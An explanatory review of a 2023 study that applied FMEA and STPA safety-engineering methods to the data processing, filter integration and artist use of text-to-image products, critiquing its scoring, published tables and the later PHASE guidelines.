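# Applying STPA and FMEA safety engineering to text-to-image model development

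## What did the study set out to test, and how was it done?

A text-to-image model is a machine learning model that generates images from a written description, called a prompt. Early examples include DALL·E, Stable Diffusion, Imagen and Parti. In August 2023, six researchers at McGill University and Google presented *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. The researchers were Shalaleh Rismani, Renee Shelby, Andrew Smart, Renelito Delos Santos, AJung Moon and Negar Rostamzadeh. They took two methods that engineers use to work out how aircraft and nuclear plants might go wrong, and applied them to the development and use of image generators. They wanted to know whether the methods would identify social and ethical risks, which neither was designed to find. The paper defines social and ethical risks as possible adverse effects on users, groups or society,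 such as discrimination or misinformation.

### What surrounds the model

A text-to-image product is a model together with the filters, interface and teams through which people use it. Rismani and colleagues call the whole product a "demo".

Before training a text-to-image model, developers collect captioned images and decide which to remove. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company used classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) to remove images of graphic violence and sexual content before training DALL·E 2. OpenAI also removed near-duplicates, because the model tended to reproduce pictures that appeared many times in the data.

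Once trained, the model usually sits between two filters. The prompt filter checks the text before the model generates an image, and the image filter checks the result before the user sees it. Both filters can let unsafe material through or block harmless material, and Getty Images, the stock-photo company, warns users of its own generator about both errors. This arrangement was still in use in 2026, when OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* described a safety model that checks all input text and images and the final output image.

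From their interviews, Rismani and colleagues describe a process in which software engineers prepare the training data, lawyers advise on privacy and intellectual property, and "responsible ML" staff, who work on the ethics of machine learning (ML), give guidelines on what the data should contain. Somebody has to choose how strict each filter is and tell the other teams. Rismani and colleagues object that many existing checks on AI measure the properties of one model, for instance with a fairness metric. Such a measurement would miss a mistake that two teams make when one hands work to the other.

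### Two methods from safety engineering

Safety engineering is a collection of analyses and management practices for controlling dangerous situations in systems made up of people and technology. This is roughly the definition given in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022), an interview study of practitioners. The paper traces the discipline to the years around the Second World War, when military operators recognised that many accidents came from avoidable flaws in design and in how people had to work with the equipment.

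The 2023 study used two safety engineering methods. In FMEA (Failure Mode and Effects Analysis), analysts list how each step or function of a system can fail and score each failure. In STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), they map who or what controls what in a system and identify when each control action becomes unsafe, which can happen even when no part has broken.

The study says engineers have used both STPA and FMEA since the 1940s. This is right for FMEA, which the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) traces to a 1949 US military procedure. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) still lists it among the basic tools. But Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, developed STPA much later, so the date is wrong for that method. The group's own 2022 paper calls STPA "relatively new".

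### The proposals it followed

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) had already proposed using FMEA on AI, as part of an internal audit that a company's own staff would carry out before launch. The auditors would start the FMEA early, use it to decide what to test first, and update it with the test results. The paper illustrated this with two invented clients. One wanted a photo booth that takes the picture when it detects a smile, and the obvious risk was that it would exclude people who express emotion differently, such as some autistic people. The other wanted a tool to screen reports of child abuse, where a false alarm might break up a family and a missed case might leave a child in danger. As far as Raji and colleagues knew, nobody had yet used FMEA to examine ethical risks in AI at production scale. Smart is also an author of the study described here.

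Rismani and Moon used FMEA to propose an analysis of "social failure modes" in a paper for IEEE's October 2021 ethics symposium (IEEE, 2021). In a later talk, *How Do AI Systems “break” Socially and Ethically*, Rismani (2022) credited that concept to Millar and proposed a "Social FMEA" for failures that arise when an AI system interacts with a person. Li and Chignell (2022), in *FMEA-AI*, adapted FMEA to fairness. They had analysts name the user groups and use a stated definition of fairness when estimating how likely and how severe a failure is.

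The case for STPA came from Dobbe (2022), whose *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* argued that no technical choice about the model can by itself make an AI system safe, because safety depends on how the model, its users and the institutions around them interact. The clearest example is predictive policing. Developers may correct the bias in a model's output, but officers still use their discretion and still make more arrests in neighbourhoods that the police already watch too closely. Data from those arrests may then go into the next version of the model. A designer who treats the model as the whole system will miss this feedback loop. Dobbe recommended STPA as one remedy, but called it naive to expect such strategies to carry over to AI straightforwardly.

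The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* recommends FMEA for ethical risks but warns that a bottom-up method cannot detect complex failures at the level of the whole system. *Toward comprehensive risk assessments* (Khlaaf, 2023) goes further, arguing that techniques from hardware safety, including FMEA, are not suitable for AI-based systems. Rismani and colleagues cite Khlaaf's report as one of several reasons to investigate safety engineering for machine learning, but they don't answer the objection. Proposals to use FMEA for AI have continued despite it, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) sets out another version, called "AI-FMEA".

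By 2023, the field had arguments, invented examples and adapted methods, but few reports of what happened when someone applied the standard methods to a current kind of AI product.

### The questions and the choice of case

Rismani and colleagues asked what STPA and FMEA can reveal about social and ethical risks when analysts examine the processes and interactions involved in developing and deploying a model. They also asked how analysts can carry out the two methods along the development pipeline to find such risks. Unlike the earlier adaptations, they set out to follow the original procedures without altering them to look for social or ethical problems. Both questions are exploratory and do not cover whether the methods find more than a competent team would find without them.

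The researchers studied professional visual artists who use image generators in their work. This use is not formally classed as safety-critical, as nuclear plants, aircraft and medical devices are, and the researchers knew they were applying the methods far outside their usual settings. They reasoned that large generative models are opaque, that practitioners want to build on them anyway, and that analyzing the surrounding processes should be most useful where few people can see inside the model. Artists were also among the first to take up these tools, and many worried about their livelihoods and the use of their work as training data.

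### Where the information came from

An FMEA or STPA is usually carried out by a company's own system experts and safety engineers, who know the system from the inside. In this study the researchers did the analyses themselves, so they first used workshops, interviews and public documents to learn how a text-to-image product is built and used.

Fifteen artists from six countries, including filmmakers, curators and digital artists, took part in the three 90-minute workshop sessions. All had worked professionally for at least a year and had used text-to-image models. They first talked about how they work, which values matter to them and when the tools had failed them. In the second session, a researcher presented a taxonomy of sociotechnical harms (those that arise from the interplay of technology and society) and led a discussion of which ones image generators might cause. The third session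 covered ways to reduce harm.

Several of the study's authors had helped write that taxonomy, and its use in the workshops affects how to interpret the results. The authors did not alter the two methods, but they used all their sources in every analysis, including a group of artists whom they had just asked to think about social harm. We can therefore credit the methods only partly for any social harms the analyses found.

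The 8 interviewees had all spent at least a year developing or evaluating text-to-image models. They included researchers, software engineers who had built parts of a product, and managers who had coordinated a release. Each interview lasted 60 minutes. The interviewer asked them to leave out anything confidential and to skip any question they could not answer otherwise. This was probably unavoidable, but it means the study's account of how teams work together contains only what employees felt free to share with outsiders.

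For the training data, the researchers relied mainly on one of the public documents, the data card for Google's Parti model, which lists the filtering steps its developers applied. The researchers say that other developers describe similar steps.

### Three stages, six analyses

The authors divided the pipeline into three stages of analysis, which they call "scopes", and examined each separately.

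- **Data processing** runs from the moment developers have identified their source datasets to the moment a training dataset is ready. How anyone collected the source data in the first place falls outside it.
- **Product integration** covers the way developers combine the model with other models in a working product. The authors assumed the simplest arrangement, with one filter for "adult" content in prompts and another for generated images, although a real product may have several of each.
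- **Use** covers what an artist does with the finished product. The authors imagined a filmmaker who generates pictures for a storyboard in order to show a client ideas for a video.

The researchers analysed a composite that does not fully correspond to any actual product. They took the data steps from one company's document, based the filters on an assumption informed by interviews and published work, and generalised the filmmaker from what the artists had described.

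The study applied two methods at each of three stages, for a total of six analyses. Rismani led them, and three co-authors gave feedback on successive versions. Each analysis took her 10 to 12 hours, or about 60 to 70 hours in total. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that Google's pilot of STPA on the reliability of its services took two engineers five months of part-time work. The two efforts had different aims, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the 2023 study was relatively quick.

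After completing the lists, the authors asked whether any of the failures and hazards at each stage could lead to social and ethical risks, and whether any were new to the literature and the media. They answered both questions themselves.

### The limits the authors declare

Rismani and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and say that they did not do a full FMEA or STPA, so they do not claim that any of their lists is complete. They studied one case, which limits what anyone can conclude about other models. Four of the six authors had carried out FMEA and STPA in training programmes or in industry, but none had ten years' experience in safety engineering. The artists and developers supplied information but took no part in the analyses. All six authors live and work in the Global North, and they acknowledge that this affects both their choice of method and their findings.

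Two other limits are more fundamental. This kind of analysis depends on how the analyst first maps the system, so a false assumption there affects everything that follows. The results are also hard to check, because most of the possible failures listed have not happened yet. The study compared its findings with the published literature, which can confirm that a known problem is real but can do little to confirm a new one.

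They also left out the model's architecture because they found it difficult to break a generative model into components, as FMEA requires, or to draw it as a control structure, as STPA requires. They chose their three stages partly because these were the parts about which they could get the most shareable information. Their focus on what lies outside the model therefore reflected both their convictions and the limits of the methods and available material. The study has no analysis of the model's interior to compare with its six other analyses.

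## How does FMEA work, and which failures did it find?

Rismani and colleagues carried out each FMEA in six steps. One of their examples, a filter that should remove sensitive records from the training data, illustrates these steps.

1. **List the functions of the system, or the steps of the process.** Here the function is to filter out records that contain sensitive data.
2. **Identify the failure modes**, which are the specific ways a function or step can go wrong. One is that the filter also removes harmless records.
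3. **Describe the effect and score its severity** from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most severe. The training dataset ends up too small, which the researchers scored 8.
4. **Find the cause and score how likely it is to occur** from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most likely. Someone has set the filter's threshold wrongly, which scored 7.
5. **Identify the controls and score detection** from 1 to 10. A high score means that the failure is hard to detect. The developers monitor how much data the filter removes, so they would probably notice, and the score is 2.
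6. **Multiply the three scores** to get the Risk Priority Number (RPN), which is 8 × 7 × 2 = 112 in this case. Analysts then recommend actions and deal with the highest numbers first.

In the second step, the researchers sorted failure modes by type. A function can fail completely, work only partly, do too much, get worse over time, or do something unintended.

### Data processing

The Parti data card lists six filtering steps, and the researchers analysed each of them:

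1. remove records identified as containing sensitive data
2. remove text that is not in English
3. remove images with "adult" content
4. remove text associated with "adult" content
5. remove pairs in which the text does not match the image well
6. remove text that consists mostly of numbers

The FMEA found 22 failure modes, between three and five for each filter. In six, a filter catches too little, in six it catches too much, and in six it doesn't work at all. The other four are unintended behaviours. Asking three standard questions about six filters produces 18 answers, so most of the list follows almost automatically from the worksheet. This is useful because it makes it hard to forget that a filter can also remove too much, but it also means the length of the list is not much evidence of insight.

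Rismani and colleagues judged that 12 of the 22 failures had clear social or ethical implications. If a filter misses sexual images, for example, the model may later generate sexual pictures of real people without their consent. The other 10 concerned image quality and how well images match prompts.

One unintended behaviour is that the filter for non-English text may remove new English words, or words that only certain social groups use, because it mistakes them for foreign ones. The model then has less chance to learn how those words are depicted, and an artist who uses them in a prompt may get poor results. New words often come from marginalised groups, so the researchers feared that this failure could put artists from those groups off using the product. They identified it by reasoning and did not run the filter on any captions, so the study does not show how often it happens.

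A filter can also do harm when it works as intended. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) examined models that learn to match images with text and found that the common practice of keeping only English image-text pairs disadvantages communities of lower socioeconomic status and makes the models worse at understanding different cultures. These models do not generate images, but developers filter the training data of text-to-image models in a similar way. An FMEA of data processing could easily miss this problem, because the filter's function is to remove non-English text, and a filter that removes all of that text and nothing else has not failed.

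Rismani and colleagues did identify the problem when they analysed the use stage, where one failure mode is that artists cannot enter prompts in their native language. A result that the data team counts as a success can therefore be a failure for the user, which is a good reason to analyse more than one stage.

### Product integration

At this stage the researchers treated the product as three parts: one filters prompts for adult content, one generates 16 images per prompt, and one filters those images for adult content. They found 14 failure modes, some of them technical. Slow image generation, for example, could damage the company's reputation but poses no obvious social or ethical risk.

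Other technical failures become social ones when they affect some groups more than others. If developers base a filter on one group's norms, it may work badly for everyone else. A model may also generate high-quality images only of Western subjects.

Another failure mode is a prompt filter that works for English but misses Arabic written in Latin letters. The proposed control is for the product team to monitor user feedback and complaints. But people who get an offensive prompt past the filter have little reason to complain, so the failure's detection score of 7 makes sense. The opposite failure is a filter that rejects harmless prompts because they contain combinations of words that tend to appear alongside harmful content.

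### Use

For the last stage, the researchers described how a filmmaker might make a storyboard in seven steps:

1. brainstorm ideas
2. develop prompts
3. enter the prompts
4. let the product generate images
5. select images
6. share the storyboard with the client
7. use the feedback to improve it

To keep the analysis simple, Rismani and colleagues examined only steps 3 to 5, and found 11 failure modes. Most are practical obstacles, such as a product that accepts only a limited set of words, or images that are poor or don't match what the artist wanted. A few could do harm directly, as when the product generates a harmful image or the artist selects one that could harm a particular audience. The researchers note that selecting such an image is not always a failure, because some artists set out to provoke.

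The worksheet lists the effect of this last failure as the artist being "dissatisfied with generated images", although the possible harm is to the audience. It lists the same effect for having too few good pictures to choose from. Analysts score severity from the effect, so they would probably underrate the harm. The analysis also stops before step 6, when the images first reach someone other than the artist.

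### Why does having no filter score so low?

Rismani and colleagues published scores for only six of the 47 failure modes, and none of the six is from the use stage. Three concern the filter for sensitive data:

- If nobody filters the data at all, the RPN is 10 × 4 × 2 = 80.
- If the filter lets some sensitive data through, the RPN is 9 × 7 × 5 = 315.
- If the filter removes harmless data, the RPN is 8 × 7 × 2 = 112.

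Leaving all the sensitive data in the training set therefore ranks below losing some harmless data, although its severity score is the highest possible.

This is defensible because an FMEA can have hundreds of entries and no team can work on all of them, so it makes sense to spend less effort on failures that are rare and easy to catch. The researchers assumed that developers would check before training that someone had filtered the data, and so would catch a missing filter before it did any harm. A filter that only partly works is more likely, and the developers might notice it only when the model reproduces something private. I expect most engineers would accept that the partly working filter, at 315, should rank above the missing one, at 80.

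Ranking the missing filter (80) below the wrong threshold (112) is harder to defend. Both failures have a detection score of 2, so the order depends on the researchers' estimate that a missing filter is less likely than a wrong threshold, and they had no data on how often either happens. If the detection score for the missing filter were 3, its RPN would be 120 and the order would reverse. A higher score might well be right, because the listed cause of this failure is that nobody required the data to be filtered, and a team that never received such a requirement may not know to check.

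### The objection to multiplying the scores

The three scores are ordinal, which means they only rank failures. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, conclude that multiplying such scores is mathematically flawed. Multiplication would make sense if the scores were real quantities, because the harm from a failure, times how often it happens, times the share of cases that nobody catches, gives an expected harm.

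They also describe several odd results that the engineer John Bowles had pointed out. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can be an RPN, and very different failures can share one. Raising a score by one point can also change the RPN by very different amounts. Scores of 3, 8 and 8 for severity, occurrence and detection give an RPN of 192, and so do scores of 8, 3 and 8. Adding one point to severity raises the first RPN to 256 but the second only to 216.

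Shebl and colleagues worry that people will start trying to lower the scores instead of preventing the failures, though they do not object to a team using scores as a rough guide. Another response is the method proposed by Franceschini and Galetto, which ranks failures from designers' qualitative judgements without first converting those judgements into numbers.

### What the car industry uses instead

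The car industry, whose scales Rismani and colleagues used, has moved away from the RPN. In June 2019, AIAG, a US industry group, announced a joint FMEA handbook with its German counterpart, the VDA, that replaces the RPN with a table of "Action Priorities" (AIAG, 2019). Analysts still give the same three scores, but they look up the combination in the table, which gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection.

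Anackovski, Kuzmanov and Pasic (2021), in *Action Priority in new FMEA as factor for Resources Management*, reproduce the table and explain its three possible results. The team must improve its controls or document why the existing ones are adequate if the priority is High, should do so if it is Medium, and may do so if it is Low.

To explain the change, AIAG's Scott Gray (2019) argued in *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* that an RPN of 80 does not show which combination of scores produced it. The missing filter has an RPN of 80, from scores of 10, 4 and 2. So does a trivial failure that is almost impossible to detect, with scores of 2, 4 and 10. The new table rates the missing filter High and the trivial failure Low.

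Rismani and colleagues cite a report on this handbook as the source of their scales, but they kept the RPN. The last column below shows the priority that the new table gives each of their six published sets of scores.

| Failure | Severity × occurrence × detection | RPN | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter lets some sensitive data through | 9 × 7 × 5 | 315 | High |
| Prompt filter is out of date and misses inappropriate language | 6 × 7 × 7 | 294 | Medium |
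| Prompt filter misses Arabic in Latin letters | 6 × 7 × 7 | 294 | Medium |
| Prompt filter rejects harmless prompts | 7 × 5 × 7 | 245 | High |
| Sensitive-data filter removes harmless data | 8 × 7 × 2 | 112 | High |
| Nobody filters sensitive data | 10 × 4 × 2 | 80 | High |

The missing filter is no longer ranked last, but it only ties with the loss of harmless data. The handbook also recommends that management review any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 and a High or Medium priority, which covers the missing filter but not the lost data. Under older practice, according to Quality Digest (2020), teams already had to give attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. A team that followed this rule would have given the missing filter attention despite its RPN of 80.

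The new table still depends heavily on individual scores. The failure involving Arabic is rated Medium, but it would be High if its severity were 7 instead of 6. It is also unclear how to score social harm on a scale made for cars. Anackovski and colleagues explain that a severity of 10 now means a danger to human life and a 9 means a breach of the law. These definitions don't much help analysts decide how severe it is when a product works badly for Arabic speakers.

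Switching from RPN to Action Priority does not necessarily reduce the work. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, simulated 10,000 combinations of scores. Acting on all High and Medium priorities, rather than on every RPN of 100 or more, made no difference to the number of actions required. Teams would have fewer actions to take only if they acted on High priorities alone.

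### Would another team find the same failures?

The best evidence on this comes from hospitals. In 2009 Shebl and colleagues recruited two teams, with 14 members in total, from two large teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust. The teams carried out separate FMEAs on the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin.

*Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) summarises the two teams' results, which differed greatly. Each team found about 50 failure modes, but only 17 were common to both. One team's RPNs added up to 1,165 and the other's to 4,518, and the teams did not agree on the five most serious failures. They made 26 and 39 recommendations, with nine in common. They agreed much more on how the process worked. In her thesis, *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Shebl (2010) concluded that teams could map a process reliably, but that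 the method was not reliable for identifying or scoring failures.

The researchers also compared the two FMEAs with 22 relevant incidents that hospital staff had reported over three years. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed. Staff report only a small fraction of incidents, so this comparison is weak evidence of how often each failure happens. Still, it shows that people who know a process well can overlook one of its ordinary failures.

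*Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety* (Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake, 2021) also used two independent teams, both made up of pharmacists, to analyse how one hospital in Sri Lanka dispensed medicines. The teams found similar totals of 48 and 42 failure modes, but their counts for each step differed. One team found 14 failure modes in giving patients their medicines with spoken instructions, and the other found six. For selecting pre-packed medicines, the counts were five and 12. These counts do not show how many failure modes the teams had in common.

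Rismani and colleagues did only one FMEA for each stage, so their study cannot show how closely a second team would agree. They also spent 10 to 12 hours on each FMEA, far less than the average of about 96 staff hours that Westgard quotes for hospitals. If the hospital results apply here, another team would probably describe the pipeline in much the same way and find many of the same filters that catch too much or too little, since the standard questions lead to these failures. It would be less likely to think of the dropped English words, and its scores could be very different.

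## How does STPA work, and which hazards did it find?

Whereas an FMEA starts with possible failures, STPA starts with the outcomes people want to avoid, because an accident can happen even when every part does what its designers intended. One example in the STPA handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018) is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software was meant to shut down the engines when sensors on the spacecraft's legs signalled touchdown. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

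Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. People, organisations and software have to keep a system within safe limits. Accidents happen when they don't do this adequately, for example because a part breaks or an instruction arrives late.

STPA has four steps:

1. Identify the losses, which are outcomes that violate something stakeholders value, and the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss in unfavourable conditions.
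2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Arrows pointing down are control actions, meaning instructions or constraints, and arrows pointing up are feedback.
3. Work out when each control action would be unsafe. It may be missing, wrong for the situation, mistimed, or stopped too soon or applied too long.
4. Find the loss scenarios, which explain what could cause an unsafe control action, or why nobody carried out a safe one.

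STPA has no equivalent of FMEA's RPN. Analysts look for what could go wrong in the worst case without estimating how likely it is, though they can rank their results by the losses involved.

### Six losses and nine hazards

Rismani and colleagues derived the losses from what the artists and developers said they valued. They used the same six at every stage: loss of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), who reused the case in *From Silos to Systems*, explained that "diversity" refers to the generated images and "accessibility" to who can use the product.

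The researchers then defined three hazards for each stage and noted which losses each could lead to.

| Stage | Hazard | Possible losses |
|---|---|---|
| Data processing | The training dataset contains low-quality text-image pairs | Creativity, efficiency, quality, reputation |
| Data processing | The training dataset contains harmful content | Accessibility, quality, reputation |
| Data processing | The training dataset is not diverse in representation | Diversity, accessibility, efficiency, reputation |
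| Product integration | The image does not match the prompt | Creativity, accessibility, efficiency, quality, reputation |
| Product integration | The product cannot generate an image | Creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, reputation |
| Product integration | The product generates an unsafe image, such as one with adult content | Diversity, accessibility, quality, reputation |
| Use | The artist cannot create a video | Creativity, accessibility, reputation |
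| Use | The artist cannot create a video that meets the client's requirements | Creativity, accessibility, quality, reputation |
| Use | The video spreads false and harmful information | Diversity, accessibility, quality, reputation |

All nine hazards can damage someone's reputation, and eight can reduce accessibility, so neither loss helps much in deciding which hazard to address first.

The list also omits losses of privacy, consent and livelihood. This is surprising, because the researchers knew that lawyers advise on the privacy of training data and that many artists fear for their income. If the product generates a sexual picture of a real person without their consent, the analysis can count this only as a loss of diversity, accessibility, quality or reputation. The person in the picture is not among the stakeholders. Leveson and Thomas allow any loss that any stakeholder finds unacceptable,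 so this limit doesn't come from STPA.

They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the hazards are supposed to define what unsafe means. For instance, the researchers illustrate the "unsafe image" hazard only with adult content, which leaves unclear whether a demeaning stereotype would count.

### A late requirement, step by step

For data processing, the researchers assumed that the responsible ML team decides what a good training dataset should contain and gives its requirements to the product team. The product team designs the filters and sets their thresholds, and an automated process applies them to the data. Of the six control actions in the diagram, the researchers examined the four that concern processing and left out the two that concern collecting source data.

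The researchers found 22 unsafe control actions. Many involve filters that remove too much or too little, as in the FMEA, and one is again the loss of new English words. But the STPA also covered exchanges between the teams, and they found that the responsible ML team might provide its filtering requirements too late for the product team to build the necessary filters.

They linked this delay to all three data hazards. Because of the delay, the product team may not know which mismatched pairs to remove, which content counts as harmful or which groups the dataset should represent. The hazards could therefore occur even if every filter worked as the team designed it.

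The published entry for this case says only that the requirements come "too late in the process". Leveson and Thomas want analysts to state the situation that makes a control action unsafe, because without it nobody can tell how late is too late. They also explain how to turn an unsafe control action into a requirement, which is usually a matter of reversing it. The preprint of the 2023 paper gives no requirement or loss scenario for this case, so the following entries are an illustration:

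- **Unsafe control action:** The responsible ML team provides the filtering requirements after the product team has started to filter the data.
- **Safety requirement:** The responsible ML team must provide the filtering requirements before the product team starts to filter the data.
- **Loss scenario:** The product team starts filtering a month early to meet a new launch date. Nobody tells the responsible ML team, which keeps working to the old schedule.

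The loss scenario leads to a more useful requirement than "be on time". The product team must report any schedule change and must not start filtering until it has the requirements. Analysts should also consider the case in which the requirements arrive on time but the product team doesn't apply them, because failing to follow a safe instruction can cause the same hazards.

In the 2024 paper, Rismani and colleagues describe a related scenario in which a responsible AI analyst has too little time before the launch to review the dataset and provide safety requirements. Management would have to allow more time or delay the launch, since reminding the analyst to be punctual would not help.

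Late requirements are a familiar problem in project management. The 2023 paper suggests that such problems may be missing from the literature because companies keep their internal processes confidential. If so, their absence is weak evidence that developers don't know about them. The STPA adds an account of how this ordinary scheduling problem can lead to a harmful dataset, and it names a team that can do something about it. The FMEA also listed the lack of any requirement as a cause of unfiltered sensitive data, but its worksheet had no place to record who should have set the requirement or when.

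The delay supports Rismani and colleagues' view that STPA accounts for how hazards are connected, because a single mistake contributes to both poor image quality and social harm. They also see it as a sign of this that all 22 unsafe control actions are linked to at least one hazard, but that is weaker evidence because the handbook requires every unsafe control action to have such a link.

### Feedback that doesn't reach the product team

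At the product integration stage, the responsible ML team designs the prompt and image filters and sets their thresholds. The product team sets the model's parameters and limits what it can generate. The researchers examined six control actions and found 16 ways they could be unsafe. For example, the new filters might not be ready when the product launches, or the prompt filter might block most of what users want to enter.

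The product team, which fine-tunes the model, might also set the wrong limits on it. The researchers traced this to missing feedback, since the product team doesn't see the results of the image filters that the responsible ML team designed.

Suppose the image filter blocks nearly every picture of people on a beach. The product team sees that the model generates beach pictures well, and the responsible ML team sees that the filter keeps out nudity, but the artist gets no picture. Testing the model alone would not reveal this problem, but a regular report to the product team on what the filter blocks probably would.

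The researchers drew the diagram for a composite product, so the gap they found is in their own understanding of how companies work. A real team would have to check whether it has the same gap. Drawing the diagram takes little effort and raises that question early. Leveson and Thomas note that missing feedback sometimes becomes obvious at this step, before anyone has listed any unsafe control actions.

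### The client's part in the filmmaker's work

For the use stage, the researchers put the client at the start of the chain. The client gives the filmmaker the requirements, goals and audience for the video, the filmmaker enters prompts into the product, and the finished video sends a message to the viewer. They found nine unsafe control actions:

- The client's requirements may be unclear, too restrictive or late.
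- The product may block the filmmaker's prompts, or the prompts may produce dull images or have their words in the wrong order. The filmmaker may also give up after a few poor results.
- The video's call to action may be unclear to the viewer, or may encourage unsafe behaviour and spread misinformation.

As far as the researchers knew, nobody had previously discussed the client's role in how artists use image generators. Including the client improves the analysis, even though late briefs are an ordinary problem in commercial film, with or without AI. In the FMEA, the researchers attributed an artist's selection of images that could harm an audience to safety filters and the training process. The STPA suggests another cause that a better filter would not fix, which is that the client never made clear who the audience was.

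The last link in the chain is less convincing because Leveson and Thomas describe control as making purposeful decisions to achieve a goal, and a video makes no decisions. The filmmaker and the client decide what it contains and whether to release it. Leveson and Thomas add that mistakes about who controls whom usually have little effect on the results, but here the mistake makes it harder to write a requirement, since nobody can require a video to check its facts.

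### Gaps in the published tables

Readers can't check most of these results because the preprint has errors in its tables. The table meant to list all 22 unsafe control actions for data processing has eight rows about product integration instead. The next table, for product integration, repeats those eight rows, although the researchers report 16 unsafe control actions for that stage. This looks like a copying mistake. Of the 22 data-processing actions, the preprint gives only two in a table and a few more in the prose.

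The nine-row table for the use stage refers to four hazards, but the text defines only three. The table links its misinformation entry only to the fourth hazard, which is probably the third in the text. If the table used the text's numbering, it would link misinformation to no hazard, and would link a filmmaker who gives up too soon to the spread of false information.

The researchers also mention an unsafe control action involving products that work well only for artists in certain socioeconomic conditions. They present it as one of their less familiar findings, but it isn't among the nine rows. The preprint doesn't list the safety requirements either, which the researchers name as an output of the analysis and which a development team would need most.

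The links between hazards and losses are not stable either. When Rismani and colleagues described the same case in the 2024 paper, they changed the links for two of the three data hazards. They now link harmful content to a loss of diversity but not of quality, and an unrepresentative dataset to a loss of creativity but not of efficiency. The same researcher led both analyses, so another analyst might well disagree about more of the links.

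### Where do the social risks come from?

Rismani and colleagues conclude that STPA can identify social and ethical risks without any change to the method. The handbook's definition of a loss is broad enough to include diversity, which partly supports their conclusion. But the method doesn't supply the list of losses. Diversity was included because artists and developers said they valued it, and this made an unrepresentative dataset an obvious hazard. If the analysts had considered only death, injury and property damage, they would probably have found few hazards in producing a storyboard.

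STPA was more useful after its first step, when it gave the analysts a systematic way to look for the people and decisions that could make a dataset unrepresentative. The risk itself is easy to suspect without STPA.

For comparison, one of the medical cases in the 2024 paper is an artificial pancreas in which a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error, decides how much insulin to give. The analysis considered death or injury and losses of quality of life, efficiency and money. The analysts found 17 unsafe control actions for the device in operation, none of them directly related to social or ethical risks.

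Yet the analysts knew from the start that clinical trials often leave out people from minority populations and people with other illnesses, so the doses that work best in trials may suit these groups less well. This problem appeared in the analysis when they examined the design of the algorithm, where one loss scenario is a training environment that excludes data from underrepresented populations. Standard STPA can therefore lead analysts to a social cause that they did not mention in any of their losses, although these analysts already knew about it.

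### PHASE, the adapted version

Rismani and colleagues developed guidelines called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) from these two cases and a third, a system that predicts sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature babies. PHASE keeps STPA's four steps, but according to a later version of the paper, the first "required a substantive reinterpretation" for AI. In that step, analysts should look for safety, performance and sociotechnical losses, and should consult regulations, existing taxonomies of harm and the people affected.

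One of the taxonomies PHASE recommends is the one the artists discussed in the 2023 workshops. PHASE thus formalizes something the earlier study did while gathering information.

PHASE also allows the control structure to change with circumstances. A sepsis warning is feedback to doctors if they are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the warning system becomes their controller and moves above them in the diagram, which gives analysts a new set of control actions to examine. When analysts develop loss scenarios, they should also consider that retraining, updates or new uses may change what an AI system can do faster than anyone updates its safeguards.

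Across the three cases, the researchers found three types of unsafe control action:

- **Functional:** a controller malfunctions, as when an insulin pump doesn't release the required dose.
- **Poor design decisions or misuse:** developers choose a filter threshold that lets harmful prompts through.
- **Communication and coordination:** model developers receive incomplete safety requirements, or too little time to meet them before launch.

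The late filtering requirements are a problem of communication and coordination. But the researchers acknowledge that STPA, and therefore PHASE, has a limited ability to represent relationships between people. It describes interactions as control and feedback, which leaves out much of how people influence one another and make decisions together. For example, an engineer might keep quiet about a bad filter because everyone else wants to launch. An analyst could draw this as missing feedback, but the diagram would not show the pressure that caused it. The handbook allows sideways arrows for other kinds of communication, but analysts examine only the control actions when they look for unsafe ones.

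The researchers tested PHASE with students on a graduate course and revised it in response. Such a trial can show where the instructions confuse beginners, but not whether a development team would find hazards it would otherwise miss. The guidelines explain what safety requirements are but not how to develop them, so a team that wants to act on its findings still needs the original handbook.

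## Does the evidence support looking beyond the model?

Rismani and colleagues conclude from their six analyses that anyone looking for social and ethical risks should examine the processes and interactions around a model as well as the model itself. A product whose parts each pass their own tests can still do harm because one team never received information that another had. An analyst can find such a hazard by mapping the product, without knowing how the model works. This matters because the staff who assess these products often understand little about the models inside them.

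The researchers report "50+" potential hazards and failures but don't explain the count. The 47 failure modes and nine hazards would make 56, and the STPAs add another 47 unsafe control actions, some of which repeat the failure modes. The researchers found these without any details of the model, which is less surprising than it sounds because most of the hazards and failures concern filters, teams and artists, and would look much the same with a different model.

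A bigger problem is that the study has no control. Nobody tested a real product's outputs, or spent the same 60 to 70 hours brainstorming, to see which risks would turn up anyway. The researchers write that they followed the FMEA procedure strictly at the product stage and did not rely on the literature to find failures. But their diagram of the study lists a literature review of existing harms as an input, along with the taxonomy of harms they presented to the artists. An analyst who has read that image generators produce stereotypes will probably think of stereotypes when filling in a worksheet on what could go wrong.

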